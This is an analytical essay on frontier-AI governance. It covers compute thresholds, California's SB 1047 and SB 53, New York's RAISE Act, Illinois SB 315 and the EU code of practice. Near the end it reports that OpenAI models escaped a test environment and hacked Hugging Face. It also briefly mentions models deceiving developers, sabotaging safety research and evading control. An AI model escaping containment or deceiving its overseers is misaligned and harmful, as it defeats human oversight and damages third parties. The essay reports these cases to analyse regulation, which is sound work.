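Another weakness of the thresholds is that they don't count the computation OpenAI's reasoning model o1 performs while answering, because that happens after training. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that o1-mini, a smaller version released alongside o1, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although Epoch AI thinks it was probably trained with fewer than 10^25 operations.

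Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal computation per answer can usually substitute for about 100 times as much training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations might then do some tasks as well as one trained with 10^26. Whoever runs the model has to pay for the extra computation with every answer, and the gains eventually level off. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model at the level of GPT-4 probably could not make good use of 100,000 times the normal computation. It also explains that legislators cannot simply count this computation toward the threshold, because whether a model exceeded it would then depend on how each customer used the model.

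Developers can also start from an existing model. In distillation, they train a new model on the outputs of an older and usually larger one, which Pistillo and Villalobos think can cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten. In model expansion, they add parameters to a trained model and continue training it, which saves between 20% and 76% of the compute. A company could combine several runs that each fall below the threshold to produce a model that would have exceeded it if trained from scratch.

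Experts disagree about whether to count fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on selected data, toward a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler would leave it out because in 2024 it typically added about 1% to the compute of the original run, and because so many companies fine-tune models that measuring each version would be a great burden. Pistillo and Villalobos would count it once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. The case for ignoring it has weakened since OpenAI released o1, because developers now do much more of their training at this stage. Ball and Ramakrishnan report outside estimates that it accounts for 10% to 20% of total training compute and that this share is rising. The EU's explanatory text already includes fine-tuning done before release, along with the computation used to generate artificial training data.

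Even a broad definition leaves some cases unclear. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether operations count twice when a run crashes and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. If two American states answered differently, the same model could be covered in one and exempt in the other.

Developers are also harder to monitor when they use alternatives to large training runs. When progress came mainly from scale, officials could track chips and electricity to see who was attempting an advance, and scaling laws helped them predict roughly what it would achieve. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that these conditions made regulation much easier to design. Officials get much less warning when a company improves an existing model with a better training method.

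### The veto of California's SB 1047

California nearly put a compute threshold into law in 2024. Senate Bill 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. It would also have covered versions of those models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Developers would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. They would also have needed a way to turn off models under their control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

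Legislators added the $100 million condition after critics warned that falling prices would bring more and more companies over the compute threshold. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost condition was already harder to meet than the compute threshold. As prices fell, reaching $100 million would have taken even more compute.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model, so it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions but not to a small model making critical decisions.

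DeepSeek-V3 supported part of the argument within three months. It performed as well as models trained with over ten times as much compute, though it was not specialised and nobody had shown it to be dangerous. The existence of dangerous small models is a better reason to extend regulation to them than to leave large models unregulated. But extending the bill to small models would also have covered start-ups and universities, which conflicts with Newsom's worry about curtailing innovation. Wiener replied that the veto left companies building a powerful technology with "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers, Legal Dive reported.

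Newsom remained open to legislation. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and asked three academic leaders for advice. The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". It advised legislators to allow for changes to both the threshold's value and the measure it uses. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. It again uses 10^26 operations, and applies its heavier duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the American advocacy group ARI, counts California as one of three states that now have a frontier safety statute.

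### Is a rough first filter good enough?

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), published two months before the veto, makes the fullest technical case against these thresholds and calls them shortsighted and likely to fail. None of the policies that used 10^25 or 10^26 included a reason for choosing that number over a higher or lower one. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so Hooker doubts that anyone could have justified a figure. Some harms, such as toxic output and leaks of private training data, already occur in models far below either threshold.

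Hooker also shows that small models can beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for instance, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has over 22 times as many parameters. But the legal thresholds are measured in operations, and a small model can use many of them if it trains on a lot of text. Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so by the formula above Falcon used only about five times as much compute. The example still supports Hooker's point, but less strongly than the parameter counts suggest.

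Heim and Koessler accept much of this but still support thresholds. They would use compute as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination and set aside the far larger number that almost certainly pose no severe risk. Developers would then test the selected models, and the results would determine what safeguards they needed. American environmental officials similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before ordering a full risk assessment. Pistillo and Villalobos also treat the threshold as a simple but imprecise way to preselect models, and propose closing its loopholes instead of abandoning it.

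This is a good answer to the complaint that a threshold covers harmless models. If the first duties are light, the developer of a harmless model loses only some time on tests. The answer is weaker when the threshold misses a dangerous model, because nobody has to test that model and it never reaches the second stage. The defence therefore depends on how often dangerous models fall below the threshold. In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. OpenAI released o1 a few months later, and other leading developers soon copied its approach.

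The EU has a partial safeguard, since the Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold as posing systemic risk. But the Commission would first have to find out about the model, and the threshold was supposed to bring such models to its attention.

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts each year to cover a set percentage of new models. Hooker would also combine compute with several performance measures in a risk index. The index would probably track danger better, but it would be harder to calculate before training, and developers could contest every measure in it.

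### Thresholds based on ability, revenue or spending

A law could cover models based on what they can do, such as giving substantial help with a cyberattack. Better algorithms, distillation and longer reasoning would not make such a rule obsolete, because it would apply however the developer produced the ability. But someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law requires testing it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and that one purpose of regulation is to gather evidence on these questions. Ability is therefore a better criterion for the second stage of Heim and Koessler's scheme than for the first.

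Revenue is easy to audit, and a company knows it before training begins. A revenue threshold also protects small firms more reliably than a compute threshold, because it doesn't depend on the price of chips. But revenue is a worse measure of danger than compute, because a start-up with billions from investors could train a frontier model before selling anything, and a retailer with enormous sales may train no models. The number of users is also a flawed measure, because nobody can count them until the developer has released the model.

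Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer as a whole once its annual spending on AI research or computing power passes a certain amount. They estimate that five to ten American companies work at the frontier. Once a company passed the limit, the law would cover everything it did, including small models such as o1-mini, and nobody would have to decide which operations belonged to which training run. The law could also address risks that do not come from any single model, such as the theft of a secret training method or sabotage by an employee.

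Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should examine a company's security, decisions and internal use of AI together, because a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. They define frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the best in performance. This definition stays up to date without revision, although someone must still measure the performance.

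A spending threshold would avoid most of the technical disputes but create some accounting ones. Companies might move work to affiliates or dispute what counts as AI research. The threshold would also miss a small company that distilled a powerful model or fine-tuned one that anyone can download. DeepSeek put the computing cost of V3's final training at under $6 million, but its total spending was much higher, and a spending rule would have covered the company only by counting that total.

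Legislators can combine a compute test with other tests. SB 1047 required a model to exceed both a compute figure and a cost figure, and SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both a compute test and a revenue test. Requiring both tests spares more small firms but also exempts more cheap, capable models. Requiring either one would cover more of those models, but it would also cover many of the small firms that legislators wanted to exempt.

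## Laws designed to be revised

Legislators in California and the EU wrote compute thresholds into statute and expected the numbers to go out of date. Only the state legislature can change the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's SB 53. The European Commission can replace the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations without new legislation, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

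Legislators can leave each technical detail in a frontier-model law to a code of practice, a public authority or the developers. Alternatively, they can keep it in the statute and commit to reviewing it on a fixed date.

### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it, assess and mitigate severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Details such as which evaluations to run and who inside the company should be responsible for them are in a code of practice rather than in the Act. Developers may follow the code to show that they meet the Act's general duties.

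Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and hundreds of companies, academics and campaign groups took part. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, after the Act's deadline of 2 May, but the experts were still far quicker than the bodies writing the standards for high-risk systems. By 1 August, the day before the duties began, the Commission had confirmed the code as an official way of complying, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025).

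The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every developer of general-purpose models. A third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to developers of systemic-risk models. Commitment 8 of that chapter shows how much detail the code adds. A developer must allocate responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. It must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, and describe the arrangement in its safety framework. If the developer later reorganises its risk department, it updates the framework, and neither the code nor the Act has to change.

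Even this much detail left questions about how to interpret Commitment 8. Fifteen months after the code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offered a legal analysis of the commitment and a checklist for developers.

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. It had listed 28 in April, but none of the eight that had since left the list was a frontier developer. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

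Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that it created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. Meta had still not signed a year later, as Soares noted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

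A company that declines to sign the code is still bound by the Act, but it has to make its own case that it complies. Signatories can point to the code, and Bertuzzi reported that they could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. These advantages became more valuable on 2 August 2026, when the Commission became able to evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

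Kaplan identifies a real weakness of such codes. Nobody elected the thirteen experts, and if their code demands more than the legislature did, the promise of lighter treatment pressures companies to accept the extra demands. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal suggests that companies can resist this pressure, at least if they have Meta's legal budget, and the EU's courts can still decide what the Act itself requires.

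A code can also end up too close to what the industry wants. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, recommended this one, arguing that AI stakeholders had helped design it and that it was "aligned with their needs", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. That may be why so many signed it.

No parliament has to vote on revisions to the code, but someone has to start them. Under the Act, the Commission's AI Office is supposed to encourage and assist reviews "as appropriate", but the Act sets no date for the first one.

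### The Commission's power to change the threshold

A delegated act lets the European Commission change details of an EU law without a full new legislative procedure. Article 51 of the AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires the Commission to use delegated acts to amend the compute threshold and to add benchmarks and other indicators as the technology develops.

The Commission first consults experts from the member states, then adopts the new figure and notifies Parliament and the Council. Either body can block it within three months, and can extend that period by another three, but neither can amend it. Either can also revoke the Commission's power. The power lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless one of the two bodies objects.

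Under the same article, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex lists the factors it must consider, including benchmark results, the size of the model and the number of business users.

There is no confirmed case of the Commission using either power by early December 2026. In July 2025 it was preparing to brief member states on plans to update the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). In an internal note from early 2026, the Commission made reviewing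 the threshold a priority for the year but ranked work on systemic-risk criteria and codes of practice lower, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act itself to postpone the high-risk rules. This took the EU less than eight months, even though it used the supposedly slow procedure. The quick procedure has been available for more than two years, with no confirmed result.

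So the formal procedure probably didn't hold the Commission back. Businesses and governments agreed that the high-risk rules needed more time, and a deadline was approaching. The threshold had no deadline, and the case for moving it depends on the purpose of the law. Raising it would suit France and Germany but free some developers from their duties, while lowering it would bring in companies that both governments want to spare. If a legislature delegates such a choice to officials, they may be no more willing to make it.

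### Do delegated powers escape scrutiny?

Critics of delegated powers fear that officials will act too readily and that elected members will barely notice. This matters for compute thresholds because they determine which companies the law covers. The European Parliament can block a delegated act, but only with a majority of all its members, including those who are absent, and it must accept or reject the act as a whole. In Britain, ministers would probably change a threshold by statutory instrument, which members of Parliament can seldom amend and very rarely reject.

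Legislators can reduce the risk by delegating less. They could, for instance, let an agency move a threshold by up to a factor of ten in either direction and require it to publish its reasons. The AI Act has no such limits.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the Attorney General issue regulations adjusting which developers the law covered. Legislators removed this power to meet opponents' concerns and replaced it with yearly recommendations from the state's Department of Technology, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The legislature kept full control over which developers are covered, but it must pass a bill to make any change.

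### State laws that leave the technical content to developers

The California study that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047 makes the case for adaptable rules. Bommasani and colleagues argued that AI evaluation was not yet a rigorous science, so early policy should produce the evidence that later policy needs. If developers disclose how they test their models and report what goes wrong, officials can find out which risks are real and which existing powers are inadequate. They called this approach "trust but verify". They also warned, drawing on the history of the internet, that early design choices can shape a system long afterwards, which is a reason to include ways of changing a rule when it is first written.

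SB 53 adopted key elements of the study, as the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) pointed out. New York then copied much of SB 53's wording into its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois did the same in its SB 315.

All three define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

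The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework for managing these risks. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final text of RAISE, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

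| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendments on 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning | Same | Same |
| Developers that need a framework | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
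| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

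Developers below the revenue limit must still report serious incidents and publish basic information about each new frontier model, but the penalties in the last row apply only to the large developers.

None of these laws specifies a test that a model has to pass. According to the Assembly committee, SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The legislature described the frontier as "rapidly evolving" in its findings, and developers are usually the first to know that a test has stopped being useful.

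Suppose a company's framework commits it to adding certain safeguards before it releases any model that gives substantial help with biological weapons. If the company releases such a model without them, the state's attorney general can sue it for breaking its own framework. When researchers devise a better test, the company can adopt it the same week without waiting for legislators to act.

There was also a political reason for this design. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine state bills, international agreements and company proposals up to June 2026. It found that the heaviest state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. All nine included a published safety framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation, which the study treats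 as an emerging consensus. This leaves open how much such laws add to what the companies already do.

The design has an obvious weakness in that it favours vague frameworks. A company can leave the attorney general very little to enforce by promising only to consider whatever safeguards seem appropriate, instead of promising specific safeguards that it might fail to provide. New York's wording is slightly stricter because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. It will depend on the officials who enforce this requirement whether frameworks become more precise.

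California's penalties are also small. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that needs a framework. The EU could fine a company with $10 billion in revenue up to $300 million.

California's SB 53 defines some reportable incidents narrowly. A developer has to report the theft of a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters) as an incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. Legislators narrowed some kinds of incident in this way before passing the bill, and California will need new legislation if the restriction proves to be a mistake. New York may have an easier remedy, because its law created an office within the Department of Financial Services that can make rules and consider additional reporting requirements, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains.

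### When developers rewrite their own frameworks

Under the state laws, large developers write their own frameworks and must review them at least once a year. If a developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, and the new framework can be less strict than the old one. The wording of the statutes therefore appears to allow a company to weaken its framework, release a model under the new version and publish its reasons a few weeks later.

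OpenAI's revision of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before any of the three laws had passed, is a useful test case. The company reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and satisfy itself that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks, saying it would deal with it through its usage rules and investigations of misuse.

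One argument for the first change is that a company's caution achieves less once a similar, less protected model is available elsewhere. But if every developer adopted the same clause, the least careful company could lead the others to relax their safeguards. SB 53 would not prevent this. It would require a company to publish its reasons, as OpenAI did voluntarily, and would let the attorney general act if the company ignored its own conditions.

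Illinois requires an auditor with no financial interest in the developer, gives that auditor access to unredacted documents and makes the developer publish a redacted copy of the report. The audits confirm that companies comply with their own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). They would therefore catch a company that ignored its framework, but a company that faithfully followed a weak framework could still pass. Earlier versions of the California and New York bills also included audits, but legislators removed them. California's audits would not have begun until 2030 because the auditing industry was too young to meet the demand, according to *SB 53*, an earlier analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

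A law forbidding any change that reduced protection would be hard to apply, because it is often unclear whether a new test is stricter than the one it replaces. A company might also keep an obsolete safeguard because removing it was legally risky. Requiring notice before a change takes effect would be a smaller step. Officials and outside researchers would have time to object, and companies could still drop tests that no longer work.

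### SB 53's yearly review

The Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the law as "designed to evolve" and the review as a way to stop growing training budgets from widening the law's scope.

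The California Department of Technology accepted public comments for its first review until 1 June 2026. It has to consider whether developers could tell before training that the law would cover them, whether outsiders could verify this, and how simple the definitions are to apply. It must also align the definitions with any federal ones, as far as the law's purposes allow. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists another every year after that, with no end date.

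The department can only recommend a new definition. If legislators accepted its first report and passed a bill during 2027, the new definition would normally take effect in January 2028, nineteen months after the department stopped taking comments. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as estimated, that compute would fall about fivefold in those nineteen months.

The terms of the review also require the department to keep the definitions aimed at models "at the frontier" and at "well-resourced" companies, which leaves little room to bring in a cheap model with dangerous abilities. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The yearly review also does not cover the content of the duties, the list of reportable incidents or the penalties.

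Reviews in New York and Illinois start later but are broader. Each state's agency can recommend any update to the law in yearly reports, which begin in January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois.

### Expiry dates

A sunset clause makes a law lapse on a set date unless legislators renew it, so it is much harder for them to ignore than a recommendation. None of the three state laws has one.

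American surveillance law offers some experience with laws designed to be revised. Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the attacks of September 2001 and set 16 of its sections to expire at the end of 2005. After short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent in 2006. One of the other two, on business records, became the legal basis for collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. When that section was about to expire in 2015, Congress had to act, and it ended the bulk collection. In March 2020 the House and Senate failed to agree on another renewal, and the section lapsed.

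An expiry date can make legislators seriously reconsider a rule, but it can also lead to routine renewal or to the loss of a rule that most of them wanted to keep. For a frontier-model law, an accidental lapse could be harmful, because developers would be free to abandon their frameworks just as their models became more capable. An expiry date also helps opponents, who only have to prevent a vote. It would be safer to attach one to a single detail, such as a compute threshold, and to specify what replaces that detail if legislators do nothing.

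### The cost of frequent change

Companies can reasonably object that it is hard to plan for a law that keeps changing. New York amended RAISE before it took effect. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced that the legislature had agreed to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A company that had started preparing for the original text would have had to change its plans three months later.

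But the amendments brought New York's law closer to California's and moved its start date to January 2027, leaving companies nine months to prepare. Developers that operate in both states probably gained more certainty than they lost.

Changes to a threshold are harder for developers to adjust to, because a frontier training run takes months to plan and carry out. A company might start a run just below the threshold, and the threshold might drop before the run ends. Legislators could avoid this by applying a new threshold only to training runs that start after a certain date. That would protect developers' plans, but the new threshold would not cover a dangerous model already in training.

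Leaving a rule unchanged can also create uncertainty if people expect it to change. Developers in California know that recommendations on the definitions will arrive by 1 January each year. In the EU, a company with a model trained using slightly more than 10^25 operations has known since mid-2025 that the Commission might raise the threshold, but not when it would decide.

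## When a law repeats duties that already exist

California, New York and Illinois let developers decide the technical content of their laws, so critics can fairly ask whether these laws only require what companies were already doing. An AI law can also duplicate older product-safety law, as the EU's did for medical devices and machinery. Or it can duplicate the laws of neighbouring governments, which is the main complaint about American state laws.

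### What developers had already promised

In May 2024, 20 leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, negotiated for a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks, assess and reduce severe risks, and protect their models against theft. In 2025, Anthropic proposed transparency rules for legislators to copy. These are two of the nine documents in which CSIS found the same core duties. The table compares voluntary practice with the state laws.

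| Duty | Voluntary practice before 2026 | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Promised in Seoul | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
| Test for severe risks | Promised in Seoul, but carried out unevenly | Large developers must explain whether and how they test |
| Describe each new model | OpenAI and Anthropic usually published a "system card" | Every frontier developer must publish a report |
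| Report serious incidents to officials | No shared commitment | Required, within deadlines |
| Report risks from internal use | No shared commitment | Large developers must send the state regular summaries |
| Protect whistleblowers | In Anthropic's proposal, not in the Seoul commitments | Required in California and Illinois, not in New York |

The duties to publish a framework, test for severe risks and describe new models largely repeat earlier promises, but not all companies had kept those promises. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for abilities linked to biological or cyber terrorism. Another watchdog, the Midas Project, graded companies on how well they had kept their Seoul promises, giving Anthropic a B minus and the other leading developers a C or worse.

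Both groups want stricter rules and chose their own criteria, so their grades are open to dispute. Three of the seven companies reported testing, and that count is harder to dismiss. A duty to explain their tests would change little for those three, but the other four would have to explain something they had left out, if the state laws cover them.

The state laws add the most by requiring companies to report incidents and the risks of internal use, which companies had made no shared commitment to do. A system card published at release comes too late to warn anyone about the risks of using the model internally before then.

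### What legal force adds

A company that broke its Seoul promises risked only bad publicity. Under California's SB 53, a large developer risks a fine if it breaks its own framework or makes misleading statements about its compliance. It can still weaken the framework, but it must make the change public.

California's protection for whistleblowers is limited. It applies to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. They are protected from retaliation if they report a substantial danger to public safety, or a breach of SB 53, to the state's attorney general or to federal regulators. An engineer on another team who notices the same danger may not be covered. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, but they can obtain only a court order and their legal fees, according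 to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025).

The first public allegation of a breach came less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model the company had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with that rating, including measures to stop them from deceiving their developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards.

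OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

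The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and there was no confirmed penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. The law did turn a complaint about a broken promise into an allegation of illegal conduct. But OpenAI's best defence was that the rule, which it had written itself, was badly written.

A far more serious incident followed in July, when OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company, alleging that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to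 test models it knew were dangerous, the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported.

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported two legal grounds for the suit, public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which both apply to businesses of every kind. It did not list SB 53 as a ground. Bonta wants the court to order better monitoring and secure test environments and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI objected that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

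The lawsuit gives critics of frontier-model laws a good argument, because the state could pursue a frontier developer without using one. Other officials were doing the same. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating several AI laboratories, and attorneys general from 15 states were seeking information from OpenAI, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

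But Bonta sued four months after the attack, and a court must still decide whether careless testing breaks laws written for other purposes. A duty to disclose and follow testing procedures applies before any attack happens. SB 53 has a gap too, because developers must report loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured, although they must also report some cases in which a model deceives them. In September Bonta, who enforces both kinds of law in California, joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general in asking Congress to regulate large AI developers, which suggests he does not think those laws are enough.

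### Medical devices and machines in the EU

Duplication with sector law is different because both sets of duties are already binding. Suppose a company sells software that finds tumours in hospital scans. EU medical-device law requires it to manage risks, run a quality management system, keep technical documentation and monitor the product after sale. The AI Act's high-risk rules require all of these again, in different words. They also add duties specific to AI, such as checking the quality of training data and designing the system so that people can oversee it. The company can combine much of the paperwork, but it still has to compare the two laws duty by duty.

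According to Mondaq, the AI Act divides regulated products into two lists. For the first, which includes medical devices, toys and radio equipment, it applies its high-risk rules directly. For the second, which includes cars, aircraft and trains, it relies on each sector's own legislation to incorporate the AI requirements. Machinery was originally on the first list, so the maker of an industrial robot with an AI safety system had to follow both the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation.

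Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules, moved machinery to the list that includes cars and aircraft. The Commission must write the relevant AI requirements into machinery law through delegated acts that apply from 2 August 2028. The robot maker will still have AI duties, but they will be in the machinery law its engineers already use.

Medical devices stay under the AI Act, but the amendment allows the Commission to limit particular duties where sector law provides equal or better protection, as long as overall protection does not fall. According to Mondaq, the Commission must specify which systems and duties are affected by 2 August 2027. Manufacturers no longer need an outside assessment just because a product contains high-risk AI, if their sector's rules let them check the product themselves against harmonised standards.

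Legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient no longer counts as one, unless its failure could endanger people. For example, the high-risk rules might not apply to a feature that adjusts a robot's speed to save electricity, but they would still apply to one that stops the robot when a worker comes too close.

Comparing duties one at a time is the right way to handle this kind of overlap, since repealing either law would also remove duties found only in that law. Deciding which duties are equivalent will be difficult. A medical-device rule on risk management may protect patients well against a faulty sensor without requiring anyone to check whether the training scans included enough older women. Manufacturers will also have only a year between the Commission's deadline and the start of their duties.

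The amendment did not change the duties on general-purpose models, and product law contained few similar duties to merge them with. Medical-device law, for example, applies to the company that sells the scanning software and does not require the developer of an underlying model to test whether the model can help with a cyberattack. The amendment did reduce the number of supervisors for some developers. If the same company builds a general-purpose model and an application based on it, the Commission's AI Office now supervises both, with some exceptions, in place of national authorities.

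### How far the American laws differ

American companies complain that they must follow different rules for the same product in different states, under a "patchwork" of state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). These totals cover all kinds of AI bills, and only three states have passed frontier-model laws.

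Those three laws cover nearly the same models and risks. A large developer can meet all the incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, or within 24 hours when lives are in danger. It can write one framework detailed enough for New York and have it audited as Illinois requires. Complying with one law does not appear to prevent a company from complying with another. The remaining burden comes from filing similar documents with several agencies, whose officials may interpret the same words differently.

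Later laws could diverge further. CSIS found that a Massachusetts bill uses California's criteria but a Michigan bill does not. The Michigan bill, which was not close to passing, would cover a developer that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million across its models in the previous year. It would require outside evaluation but let each developer decide whether and how to report incidents. The existing frontier-model laws therefore give little support to the complaint about a patchwork of rules, though it is more plausible as a forecast.

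Under a single American law, developers would still have separate duties in Europe. The EU's code covers risks that the state laws omit, such as large-scale manipulation, and sets four reporting deadlines, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to health, property or fundamental rights. Governments can reduce this kind of duplication without adopting identical laws. For example, SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's.

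### The administration's moves against state laws

Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, would remove the patchwork more completely. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, tried to use a budget bill to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

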